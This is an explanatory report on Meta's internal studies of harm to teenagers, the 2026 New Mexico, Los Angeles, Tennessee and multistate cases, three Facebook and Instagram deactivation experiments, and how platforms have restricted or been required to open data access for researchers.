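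The state used Meta's internal documents and former employees' testimony to prove what the company knew, and relied on outsiders to prove what happened to children on the platform. State agents set up accounts for invented children and recorded the sexual solicitations the accounts received and how Meta responded. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified, as did Béjar, who is now a fellow at a research centre that McCoy co-founded. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports that lawyers also referred in court to a study of Instagram's teen accounts that the two men wrote with Laura Edelson. They and their colleagues tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools and judged that only eight worked fully. Meta disputed the study.

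The university is praising its own staff here, and an outsider can't tell how much weight the jury gave them. Still, the two kinds of evidence complemented each other. To prove deception, a plaintiff has to show that what a company said differed from the truth, and Meta could have disputed its own documents more easily if nobody had independently tested the product.

A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. The plaintiff was a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since she was a small child and later had depression and anxiety. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that the damages were $6 million, half of them punitive, and that Meta was to pay 70%, or $4.2 million. It was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products.

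Her lawyers showed the jury a Meta study called Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that the company ran with the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision and other household factors had little association with how attentive teenagers said they were to their own social media use. The finding was awkward for Meta, which recommends parental controls. But a survey can't show that controls don't work, because parents may impose them on the children who already have the most trouble. O'Connor quotes messages in which Meta's lawyers tried to block or redesign a study that, from its name and partner, appears to be MYST. If so, at least part of the study went ahead despite their efforts.

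Meta said after the Los Angeles verdict that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. Neither jury had to decide how Instagram affects the average teenager. The New Mexico jurors decided whether Meta had misled people, which a company can do even about a small risk, and the Los Angeles jurors decided what had happened to one person. Researchers can learn very little from either verdict about how much social media contributes to adolescent depression, but the New Mexico verdict is good evidence that Meta's public statements did not match what it knew privately.

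### Appeals, Tennessee and the settlement with the states

In the second phase of the New Mexico case, a judge sitting without a jury ruled in August 2026 that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reported that he also imposed safety measures for five years, including limits on teenagers' monthly use and a ban on romantic conversations between children in the state and Meta's AI chatbots. But according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the judge thought that free-speech law and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm or to endless scrolling. Meta said it would appeal, which the state's attorney general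 expects to take "months, if not years".

(In October another New Mexico case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, produced a far larger order, $25 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).)

The judge in Los Angeles denied a new trial in June. She wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw (quoted in CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). Google and Meta continued to contest the verdict in July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*).

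Tennessee also took Meta to a jury trial over claims that the company had concealed harm to young people's mental health. A Meta safety executive testified that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but believed there was no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm argued that protecting children also protects profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. The case ended in a settlement rather than a final judgment. Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center*, reported that the settlement was a record sum for the state and included new safety rules.

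The largest case, brought by the 29 states, went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. MLex's *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony* (2026) reported that Meta had asked the judge to keep Béjar from testifying, arguing that he had destroyed evidence by using disappearing messages to talk to state attorneys general. He testified anyway. Mosseri then faced questions about how few teenagers used "Take a Break", and Fortune (2026) reported that he disagreed with the lawyer's emphasis on those numbers.

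Meta settled in the trial's second week, before Zuckerberg had to testify. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) describe the terms in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and will pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit and a block at night, which only a parent can lift. Given the experience with break reminders, making the limits the default was probably the most useful thing the states could have asked for.

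The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, raw data, internal documents and communications. No outside researcher has had nearly this much access. However, the auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the settlement. The auditor's recommendations don't bind the company, although Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If he is right, the public won't learn what the auditor found in the data.

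The settlement does not resolve the claims of families and school districts. In June, before the settlement, Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reported more than 3,300 cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court.

### Are the documents old, partial and easy to misread?

Since 2021, Meta has given much the same response to the documents, saying that they are old, that critics take them out of context and that outsiders misread them. On its website, Meta accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of using "snippets of conversations or cherry-picked quotes" to mislead people about its record.

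Haugen's documents date from 2021 or earlier, Béjar's survey is from 2021, and Instagram has since introduced separate teen accounts with stronger protections, so the 13% can't be taken as a current rate. More recent documents are missing mainly because Meta doesn't publish them. Meta has the means to repeat the survey, and its not publishing newer results is a reason to suspect that they would not be much better.

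The complaint about context is stronger for some documents than for others. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*, mentions an internal chat in which Meta researchers voiced concerns about compulsive use. Such a chat is evidence of what a few employees thought at the time, and people exaggerate and joke in chats. More context would not erase the main result of a survey of 238,000 people. Context did help Meta on the 2019 research, where the results for the 11 other problems changed the overall impression, but it did not improve the body-image result.

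The slide about "one in three" girls shows that misreading can start inside the company, because Meta's own researchers wrote the misleading summary. Meta published two of the slide decks in 2021 with its own annotations, which is the right response to a misreading, and it could do the same with the rest of the archive. In court, Meta's lawyers had weeks to supply any context they wanted, and both juries still ruled against the company. Jurors are not peer reviewers, and lawyers choose documents to win, but by then people had seen more than snippets.

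### The plan for Jonathan Haidt

Documents that became public in October 2026 concern research done outside Meta. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) reported an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt. UA.News' *Meta discussed a way to turn academics against psychologist Haidt*, relaying a report by The Verge, traces the idea to meeting notes from March 2023, a month after Haidt began publishing his theories online more actively. The notes, which mention a "whisper strategy", are full of typos and abbreviations, so they may record a brainstorm rather than a decision. It is unknown whether Meta acted on them.

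According to *Meta tegen Haidt*, on the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen, the notes also suggest getting a "Gellman" to write a critical piece. This is presumably Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who had already criticised Haidt's research on his blog. Gelman says Meta never approached him and calls the revelation absolutely horrible.

Other critics of Haidt were also angry, because readers began to doubt their sincerity. The psychologist Candice Odgers denied in print that anyone had paid her. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, danah boyd (2026) writes that she and many other scholars who disagree with him knew nothing of the plan. She has worked in the technology industry, though never at Meta, which she considers "unethical to the core". She thinks that technology does not explain the problems of the teenagers she has studied, and that taking it away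 will not solve them.

She also describes pressure from the other direction. She led the research for a task force on internet safety. Richard Blumenthal, then an attorney general and now a senator, disliked its findings on sexual predators and, she says, told her to find different data. A television journalist later spent weeks investigating whether she had falsified results for the industry, found nothing and dropped the story.

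Meta could have carried out the plan for Haidt without bribing or deceiving any scientist, because Gelman already held the view that Meta wanted people to hear. If Meta had quietly promoted that view, readers would have seen sincere criticism without knowing why so much of it was reaching them. With the heart drugs, companies similarly favoured scientists who already agreed with them. But Meta's plan need not have involved paying anyone, so a rule that makes scientists declare their funding would not have revealed it.

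None of this is evidence for or against Haidt's view, since a company would want to discredit a damaging claim whether it was true or false. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is now large enough to cause changes across whole populations, while other researchers find a much weaker link between social media and harm. But Meta has made life harder for the scholars whose conclusions suit it, because they now have to prove that they reached those conclusions on their own.

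Meta also planned to influence research that was not hostile to it. O'Connor quotes documents about working with the National Academy of Sciences on young people's mental health, in which Meta aimed to "get credit" for studying its own products and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions" the academy would explore. In another document, staff compared possible survey questions. They liked a question about whether Meta's interests and those of parents are the same, because they already knew the company's messages could shift the answer. A question about how well Meta solves the problems on its platforms was less welcome, because it presumed there were problems.

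### If studies become evidence, companies may stop studying

After the verdicts, Jonathan Vanian wrote for CNBC in March 2026 that internal research on harm had become evidence against the company that did it, so a company that wants to stay out of court may decide to do less of it. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts the same effect from any rule that requires disclosure of bad results.

Within weeks of Haugen's leak, Meta had tightened its rules on research into sensitive subjects such as children, harassment and race, according to internal documents that *The Washington Post* described in 2025. Researchers could bring in lawyers, so that attorney–client privilege might keep the work out of court, or they could describe their findings in vaguer language. Privilege proved less reliable than Meta had hoped. O'Connor thinks staff wrote so frankly about how to shape research because they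 had copied in lawyers and assumed that nobody outside the company would ever read what they wrote.

Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and studied its virtual-reality products, has accused the company of going further and erasing data on the grooming and sexual abuse of children in virtual reality. Meta had pointed to privacy laws that restrict what a company may keep about children under 13 without a parent's consent, an explanation Sattizahn (2025) rejects in his written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. Under those laws, a company can't keep a recording of a child just because it is important, but nothing in Meta's explanation would stop it from writing down, without names, how many children had reported such an experience.

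Leaks and lawsuits do not explain all of this. Duffy writes that in the autumn of 2018, three years before Haugen's leak, Facebook employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless feeds. They suggested bringing in outsiders, including Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google, but some worried that Harris might recommend changes that the product teams would refuse to make. The audit never took place, though Meta says it did other research that led to parental controls and safer default settings. Eight years after the proposal, a Meta executive told the Tennessee jury that there was no evidence of addiction, although the company had passed up a good chance to look for it.

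Meta kept studying harm after 2021. It told the *Post* that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on the safety of young people. That number is little evidence of how searching the studies were, since it would include a study that asked only about social support. But the evidence better fits a company that does research more cautiously, with lawyers choosing the questions, than one that has given it up.

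How strongly liability discourages research depends on what courts punish. If they punish companies for knowing about harm, a company is legally safest when it doesn't look for any. The New Mexico jury punished Meta for misleading the public, which a company can avoid by either learning less or claiming less. Learning less is more tempting as long as companies can reassure the public without evidence. American advertising law already expects a company to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about its products. If regulators applied this firmly to safety claims, a platform that had never looked for harm could not tell parents that its product was safe. The settlement with the states partly achieves this, because it forbids Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features and lets an auditor check whether it complies.

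The guaranteed $12 billion, spread over ten years, is $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. A law professor told NPR that it was "hardly a body blow". Knowing its users well is probably worth more to a company of that size than the lawsuits cost, so it will keep measuring whatever affects its revenue. The studies most at risk are those with no commercial use, such as a five-year survey of teenagers' moods.

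Outsiders can do some of the research that a cautious company gives up. The agents in New Mexico needed only a few false profiles to find out what happens to a 13-year-old girl on Instagram, and Meta could not have prevented that by closing its research department. But the agents could not have used false profiles to learn that 99% of teenagers would not switch on an optional reminder to take a break. Only Meta had the data to predict that, and the public found out because someone at the company made the forecast and wrote it down.

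## Experiments on social media, run with and without the company

Instagram's surveys of teenagers lacked a comparison group, which a deactivation experiment provides. Researchers recruit people who already use a platform, pay a randomly chosen group to stay off it for some weeks, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so any clear difference in their answers is probably an effect of staying off the platform.

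Between 2018 and 2020, outside academics ran one such experiment on Facebook, Meta started another, and academics and Meta ran a third together.

### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that did not need Facebook's permission. The researchers bought Facebook advertisements for a paid study of "internet browsing", and about 1.9 million people saw them. They asked the people who signed up how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, and based the main results on the 1,661 who would do it for less than $102. They paid a randomly chosen 580 of these people $102 to leave Facebook until just after the American midterm elections of November 2018. A person's public profile page disappears when the account is inactive, so the researchers used software to check each page about four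 times a day. The accounts were inactive on 90% of these checks.

Leaving Facebook raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people up about four places. On a happiness scale from 1 to 7, where the average was about 4.5, leaving added 0.12. The researchers estimated that the benefit was 25% to 40% of that of a typical psychological intervention, such as therapy or a self-help course. People who left also knew less about the news and had somewhat less polarised political opinions. About 80% of them thought the break had been good for them.

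These results were less damaging to Facebook than many critics would have predicted. Simply comparing heavy and light users in the same data gave a figure about three times as large, probably in part because unhappy people spend more time on Facebook.

The Sloan and Knight foundations paid for the study. The researchers were independent of Facebook, but two disclosed ties to other technology companies. Hunt Allcott worked for Microsoft Research, and Matthew Gentzkow consulted for Amazon. The researchers released the results in January 2019, less than three months after the four weeks ended, and published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

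The main weakness was that the team had to rely on participants' own reports for much of what they did. A month after the experiment, those who had left Facebook reported using its mobile app 23% less than the others. Among iPhone owners, who could look up the figure in their phone's settings, the gap was only 8% and could have been due to chance. Facebook's own records would have shown how much each group actually used the app.

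### Project Mercury

Meta began planning its own deactivation experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, in late 2019. The details come from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts' brief against Meta and other platforms. The plan was to ask randomly chosen people to give up both Facebook and Instagram for a month. Meta and the research company Nielsen would combine survey answers with Facebook and Instagram logs and records of smartphone use. Staff believed the design was "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

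In a pilot study by Meta, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project on the grounds that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased the answers.

Some people at Meta doubted this explanation. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could account for the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third warned that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies.

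Meta did not publish Mercury's results. They became public in November 2025 because, as the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National reported, the plaintiffs had obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

The pilot is weaker evidence than the headlines about it suggested. The passages that the lawyers quote give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and small effects take many participants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations by comparing two groups, researchers need about 1,900 people in each group. For an effect of 0.06, they need about 4,400. They need fewer if they also ask how people felt beforehand. If Mercury's pilot had only a few hundred participants, a clear improvement would mean either that the effect was much larger than in the 2018 experiment or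 that the result was due to chance.

In December 2020, about three months after the date on the slide with the pilot's results, Meta answered written questions from the US Senate. Two of them asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression, and with more signs of anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both. The plaintiffs call this a lie. The pilot results they quote don't prove that, because they are about people in general, not teenage girls. But Meta could easily have looked for a correlation, since it had usage logs and survey researchers and had just planned a study combining logs with surveys.

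In the same month, a Meta economist circulated a list of reasons to worry about users' self-control. One reason was an experiment in which a one-month break from Facebook improved well-being. The reported Mercury pilot lasted only a week, so the economist was probably referring to the 2018 study. If so, Meta's staff had better evidence about their product from outside researchers than from the company's own unfinished experiment.

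### The joint experiment before the 2020 election

As Mercury was ending, Meta was helping with a much larger experiment of the same kind. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), which reports that experiment, reused key elements of the 2018 design. Eight of its 27 authors listed Meta as their affiliation.

With Meta's help, the researchers could put invitations at the top of people's feeds. They invited 10.6 million adult Facebook users and 2.6 million adult Instagram users, and ended up with 19,857 participants from Facebook and 15,585 from Instagram. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for the first week. Meta deactivated the accounts and could see in its records who came back.

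Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged across the three emotions and two platforms, the change was equivalent to about four in every 100 people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be chance. Its plausible range is about 0.03 to 0.09, which puts the 2018 figure at the top.

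The Instagram result is less certain. Taken alone, it would be statistically significant by the usual test (*p* = 0.016). But the researchers had promised to correct for all 61 of the experiment's main outcomes, most of them political, and after this correction it was not significant (*q* = 0.139). The drop in votes for Donald Trump also lost its significance after the correction, which critics cite as an example of a stricter standard for harms. However, the academics had the final say over the analysis plan, so the correction is not in itself a sign of Meta's influence. They also published both numbers, so readers who care only about emotional well-being can use the uncorrected one.

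Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits the concern that Instagram is worst for young women.

Meta's involvement also helped to show how people used the time they saved by leaving its platforms. In 2018, participants said that they spent less time on other online activities and more with friends, with family and watching television. But in 2020, software on the phones of participants who agreed to tracking showed that about three-quarters of the time saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did essentially all of the time saved by leaving Instagram. The pandemic may explain part of the difference, since there was less to do outside the home in 2020. Whatever the reason, the 2020 experiment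 mostly compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, rather than with spending time away from a screen.

| | Outside experiment, 2018 | Project Mercury, 2019–20 | Joint experiment, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Academics | Meta, with Nielsen | Academics and Meta |
| Participants | 1,661 | Not in the published passages | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram |
| Time off | Four weeks | One week in the pilot, a month in the plan | Six weeks, against one week for the comparison group |
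| Effect on well-being or emotional state | 0.09 standard deviations better | Better, by an unknown amount | 0.060 better without Facebook, 0.041 without Instagram |
| When the public learned the result | January 2019 | November 2025, through a lawsuit | April 2025 |

The joint team took about four and a half years to release its results on emotions, while the outside team took less than three months. This was partly because the joint project was mainly about politics. The researchers originally planned to publish the political and emotional results in one paper, but later decided they needed two. There is no evidence that Meta caused the delay. In the meantime, Haugen leaked Instagram's research, dozens of states sued Meta, and much of the public argument took place without the best experimental evidence on adults.

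### Did expectations spoil the result?

When the Mercury documents came out, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had dropped the study because its method was flawed, not because of what it found, TechSpot reported. According to Fast Company, he blamed "expectation effects". People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better when they stop using it, or say they do, even if Facebook does them no harm. Drug researchers deal with this by giving some patients a dummy pill, but a study of quitting Facebook can't do the same, because people know whether they are still using it.

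This is a reasonable objection, and some of the 2018 results support it. People who began with a good opinion of Facebook were less likely to think that leaving had been good for them. The improvement was also clearest when people looked back over four weeks. When the researchers texted them to ask how they felt at that moment, the answers were only slightly better, and the difference could have been chance. People's beliefs about Facebook probably affect how they summarise the past month more than how they describe the past ten minutes.

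There is also evidence against it. The 2018 team asked participants whether they thought the researchers had an agenda, and the effects were similar among those who thought the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad and those who did not. This rules out people giving answers to please the researchers, but not people sincerely expecting to feel better. Behaviour also changed, however, with 5% of those who had been paid to leave still having inactive accounts nine weeks after the experiment, compared with 2.5% of the others. And the people with a low opinion of Facebook may have been right about its effect on them.

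Even if the objection is correct, it is a poor reason for what Meta did. It applies to every deactivation study, and Meta's researchers must have known when they designed Mercury that people would notice they had left Facebook. They did not need a pilot to find this fault, but Meta seems to have treated it as fatal only after seeing the results.

The objection also implies that Mercury could have produced evidence for Facebook but not against it. If the press had led people to expect relief, and they had felt no better after a week away, this would have been strong evidence in Facebook's favour, and Meta would have had a strong reason to publish it.

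Meta could have published the pilot with a warning that participants' expectations may have influenced the results, and let readers judge how much that mattered. Publication would probably have done Meta little damage, because the 2018 experiment had already found a similar improvement.

The company could also have changed Mercury's design. Its researchers could have asked people beforehand how they expected to feel, then checked whether only those who expected relief got it. As another partial remedy, the joint experiment had its comparison group leave the platform too, for one week, so everyone knew they were in a study about leaving. This reduces the difference between the groups but doesn't remove it, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that people's knowledge of the experiment may have influenced their answers. Eight Meta researchers co-authored the paper, which includes that caveat,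 so the company evidently did not think the problem made such a study worthless.

Unlike outsiders, a platform can also change the product slightly for some users without telling them which version they have, as Instagram did when it hid like counts. Users' expectations then affect the results much less. But experiments on people's emotions need their consent. In 2014, Facebook faced an outcry after it published a study that had secretly altered the emotional tone of users' feeds.

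Stopping the pilot is therefore easier to defend than hiding its result. The most distinctive finding the public missed was about social comparison. The 2018 study measured loneliness, depression and anxiety but not social comparison, and the joint study asked only about happiness, depression and anxiety.

### What a few weeks away cannot show

All three experiments probably miss some of the harm social media might do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that depression or extremism may build up over years, and a few weeks away would not undo it. Someone who leaves Facebook also still lives among people who use it, so paying a few thousand scattered people to leave will not show whether Facebook has changed how a whole school or country behaves.

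The paper treats short experiments as one design a company could use to tilt research towards finding no harm. A company choosing designs in private may use them that way, but academics with foundation funding also chose a short experiment in 2018. They had little alternative, since hardly anyone would give up Facebook for five years in return for a research payment. The 2018 team compared participants' answers to daily text messages week by week and found no sign that the benefit of giving up Facebook grew over the four weeks, though the measurements were too imprecise to rule out growth.

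Researchers could study Facebook's effect on whole communities because it opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005. This let them compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that were still waiting. As Allcott and colleagues recount, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They did not need Meta's permission. But during the rollout Facebook had no news feed and far fewer users, so their estimate may not apply to the product people use now.

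### Independence by permission

The deactivation experiment was one part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. In other parts, researchers replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first, removed posts that other users had reshared, or reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources, and then looked for changes in political attitudes. No outsider could have run these experiments alone, because only Meta can change the feed on such a scale.

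The agreement gave the academics more control than company-funded researchers usually have. They took no pay from Meta, registered their plans before they saw the results, and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could not block publication of any finding. Under these terms, Meta could not have done to this project what it did to Mercury.

But Meta kept the raw data, and its own researchers did the work that required access to it. The academics therefore depended on Meta's staff to tell them how the systems worked and what data existed, and they couldn't ask for records they didn't know about.

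Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. In "Independence by Permission", published in *Science* in 2023, he wrote that the research was rigorous and trustworthy. He still did not consider the project a model for future work between companies and academics, because the academics were independent by Meta's permission, which in his view is not real independence.

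Wagner distinguishes the quality of a study from the reliability of the arrangement behind it. A reader can trust the figure of 0.060 standard deviations and still worry about which studies Meta would refuse. If a company agrees to joint research only when it expects tolerable results, the published papers can all be honest and still be misleading as a collection. Nobody has shown that Meta chose the election project for this reason. It agreed before it knew the results, and some of them were unwelcome.

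### A feed that changed during the study

Meta's control over the product gave it another kind of influence, which the agreement did not remove. The experiment that compared Facebook's usual feed with a newest-first feed found that people with the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made the usual algorithm look protective. But after the November election, while the experiment was still running, Meta made emergency changes to the usual feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 critique in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes reduced the misinformation that the comparison group saw, and that the original paper had not taken them into account.

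Suppose, using invented numbers, that the algorithm normally shows people five misleading posts in every 100, and a newest-first feed shows them four. If emergency measures temporarily cut the algorithm's figure to three, researchers running an experiment then would find that the algorithm shows people less misinformation than the newest-first feed, although it normally shows them more. Their measurements would be correct, but readers would still draw the wrong conclusion about the algorithm's usual effect. Bagchi and colleagues did not have their own experiment to show what the normal feed would have done.

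The researchers stood by their results and replied that they had warned in the original paper that the findings might differ with another algorithm or at another time. This is true, but a general warning is much less useful than knowing that the company had made specific changes partway through the experiment, aimed at one of the things the study measured. The critique does not suggest that Meta made the changes to influence the study. Meta had a good reason to act against false claims of fraud, whatever this did to the experiment.

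This problem affects the deactivation results less. Participants regained access to their accounts on 4 November, the day after the election, so most of the emergency measures came too late to affect the comparison. But any experiment on a platform tests the product only as it was during the experiment. Meta has since reduced the political content in people's feeds, for instance, and only the company has a full record of its other changes.

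A future agreement could require the company to log any changes it makes to the product during a study and share the log with the outside researchers. It could also let them repeat the experiment later, under ordinary conditions. Neither would require the company to publish private messages or trade secrets.

The joint project combined abilities that neither side had alone. Meta could recruit tens of thousands of people, alter their feeds and check their behaviour against its logs, while the academics could publish an unwelcome result and expect readers to believe it. But the academics could not make Meta take part, and still cannot. Both published deactivation experiments were limited to adults, so neither measured what happens when a 14-year-old girl leaves Instagram. Outsiders could try a small study with parents' consent, but they would probably need Meta's help to run one large enough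 to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

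## What happened when platforms closed or had to open their data

Most outside researchers studying social media have worked without the kind of help that Meta gave the 2020 election project. They collected public posts and advertisements in bulk, often through an API (application programming interface), which a platform sets up so that outside software can request its data. Others used scraping, in which software copies what a web page displays. A platform can close its API and forbid scraping, and between 2021 and 2024 Facebook and Twitter shut out many researchers who depended on these methods.

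### Three closures

The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. Facebook published a library of political ads, but the library did not show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues therefore recruited thousands of volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. The team could then study how campaigns targeted people, and also found political ads that Facebook had failed to label as political.

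Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, and suspended the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It said the extension scraped data without authorisation, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. The extension kept working in volunteers' browsers, but the team lost its other access to Facebook data. Edelson said the suspensions also cut off more than two dozen researchers and journalists who got data through the project.

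As an alternative, Facebook let approved academics study a set of targeting data on the company's own system. The data covered only ads that Facebook had classed as political, so nobody could use it to find political ads that Facebook had missed.

Twitter was the easiest large platform to study. From 2021, approved academics could download 10 million public posts a month, from any year, for free. Twitter, now called X, ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it. *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, put the cheapest package at $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), X has also sold a smaller package for $5,000 a month. Even that costs $60,000 a year, which few research grants could cover for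 data alone.

The best count of disrupted projects comes from a September 2023 survey of 167 researchers, which the Coalition for Independent Technology Research conducted at the request of Reuters. The researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. The coalition campaigns for data access, and people who had lost a project were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't show what share of research on Twitter stopped. It also leaves out studies that nobody started because the data had become too expensive.

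Meta's CrowdTangle showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram in near real time. Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered the Meta Content Library in its place. The library is better in some ways, since it includes comments and view counts. But researchers have to apply through an archive at the University of Michigan, and most journalists don't qualify. The Center for Social Media and Politics mentions complaints about data quality and how long applications take. Nobody seems to have counted how many studies ended because CrowdTangle closed.

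Research continued after all three closures, but it became slower or more expensive, and the companies gained more say over who could do it. This matters for the new limits on teenagers' use that Meta accepted in its settlement with the American states. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. She is the lead author of a British taskforce's report calling for better access.

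### Cambridge Analytica and the privacy argument

Platforms usually defend restrictions on data access by citing their users' privacy. The Cambridge Analytica case, which began with an academic, made people take this argument seriously. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed his app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends, so by the company's estimate he may have obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. After the press exposed this in 2018, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion.

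A company that has paid such a fine has good reason to be careful about giving private data to academics, who can lose it, misuse it or pass it on. But privacy is a weak reason for closing the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers chose to install an extension built to copy ads, or CrowdTangle, which covered public posts. Kogan, by contrast, got data about people who had never agreed to take part, through a channel open to ordinary app developers.

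The privacy argument is weaker still for X, which would sell the same public posts to anyone who paid. A high price keeps out doctoral students but doesn't protect the privacy of the people who wrote the posts.

### Social Science One

In April 2018, weeks after the scandal broke, Facebook agreed to share data through a new body called Social Science One. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, set it up so that foundations would pay for the research, academics would choose the projects and Facebook could not block publication. This dealt with three of the four parts of independence, but Facebook still controlled access to the data.

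King expected the main dataset to take two months, but it took 20. In the summer of 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. Facebook released the data in February 2020. The dataset covered about 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with counts of how often users viewed, shared or liked each one, broken down by age group, sex, country and month.

Facebook protected users with differential privacy, which adds random noise to every count so that nobody can confidently tell from the data whether a particular person clicked on a particular link. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2,000 views. A link that 500 young women in one country saw could easily appear with 2,500 views, or with minus 1,500. Averaging over 10,000 links shrinks the noise to about 20 views (2,000 divided by the square root of 10,000). Researchers could therefore study broad patterns but learn little about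 small groups or unpopular links.

The data also contained an error unrelated to the noise. In August 2021 Facebook published a separate report on its most widely viewed content. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared it with the dataset and found that they didn't match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. These people were presumably less interested in politics, so a study using the dataset would have overestimated how much political news the typical American saw.

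Facebook apologised for the error and called it a technical mistake. There is no evidence that it was deliberate, but researchers had been using the data for about 19 months. A researcher who notices one odd number in such a dataset can easily attribute it to the noise, and Giglietto could catch the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

### How Article 40 works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced this voluntary system with a legal duty. Article 40, which has separate rules for public and non-public data, applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) counts about 25 of them. The examples in the table come from a European Commission official's talk, which Alliancy reported in *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données* (November 2026).

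| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who may apply | Researchers without commercial interests who can protect the data, whether or not they work at a university | Researchers at a research organisation, for one specific project |
| Who decides | The platform, supervised by the Commission | A national regulator |
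| Examples | Posts, likes and shares | Which posts individual users saw, and results of tests of the algorithm |

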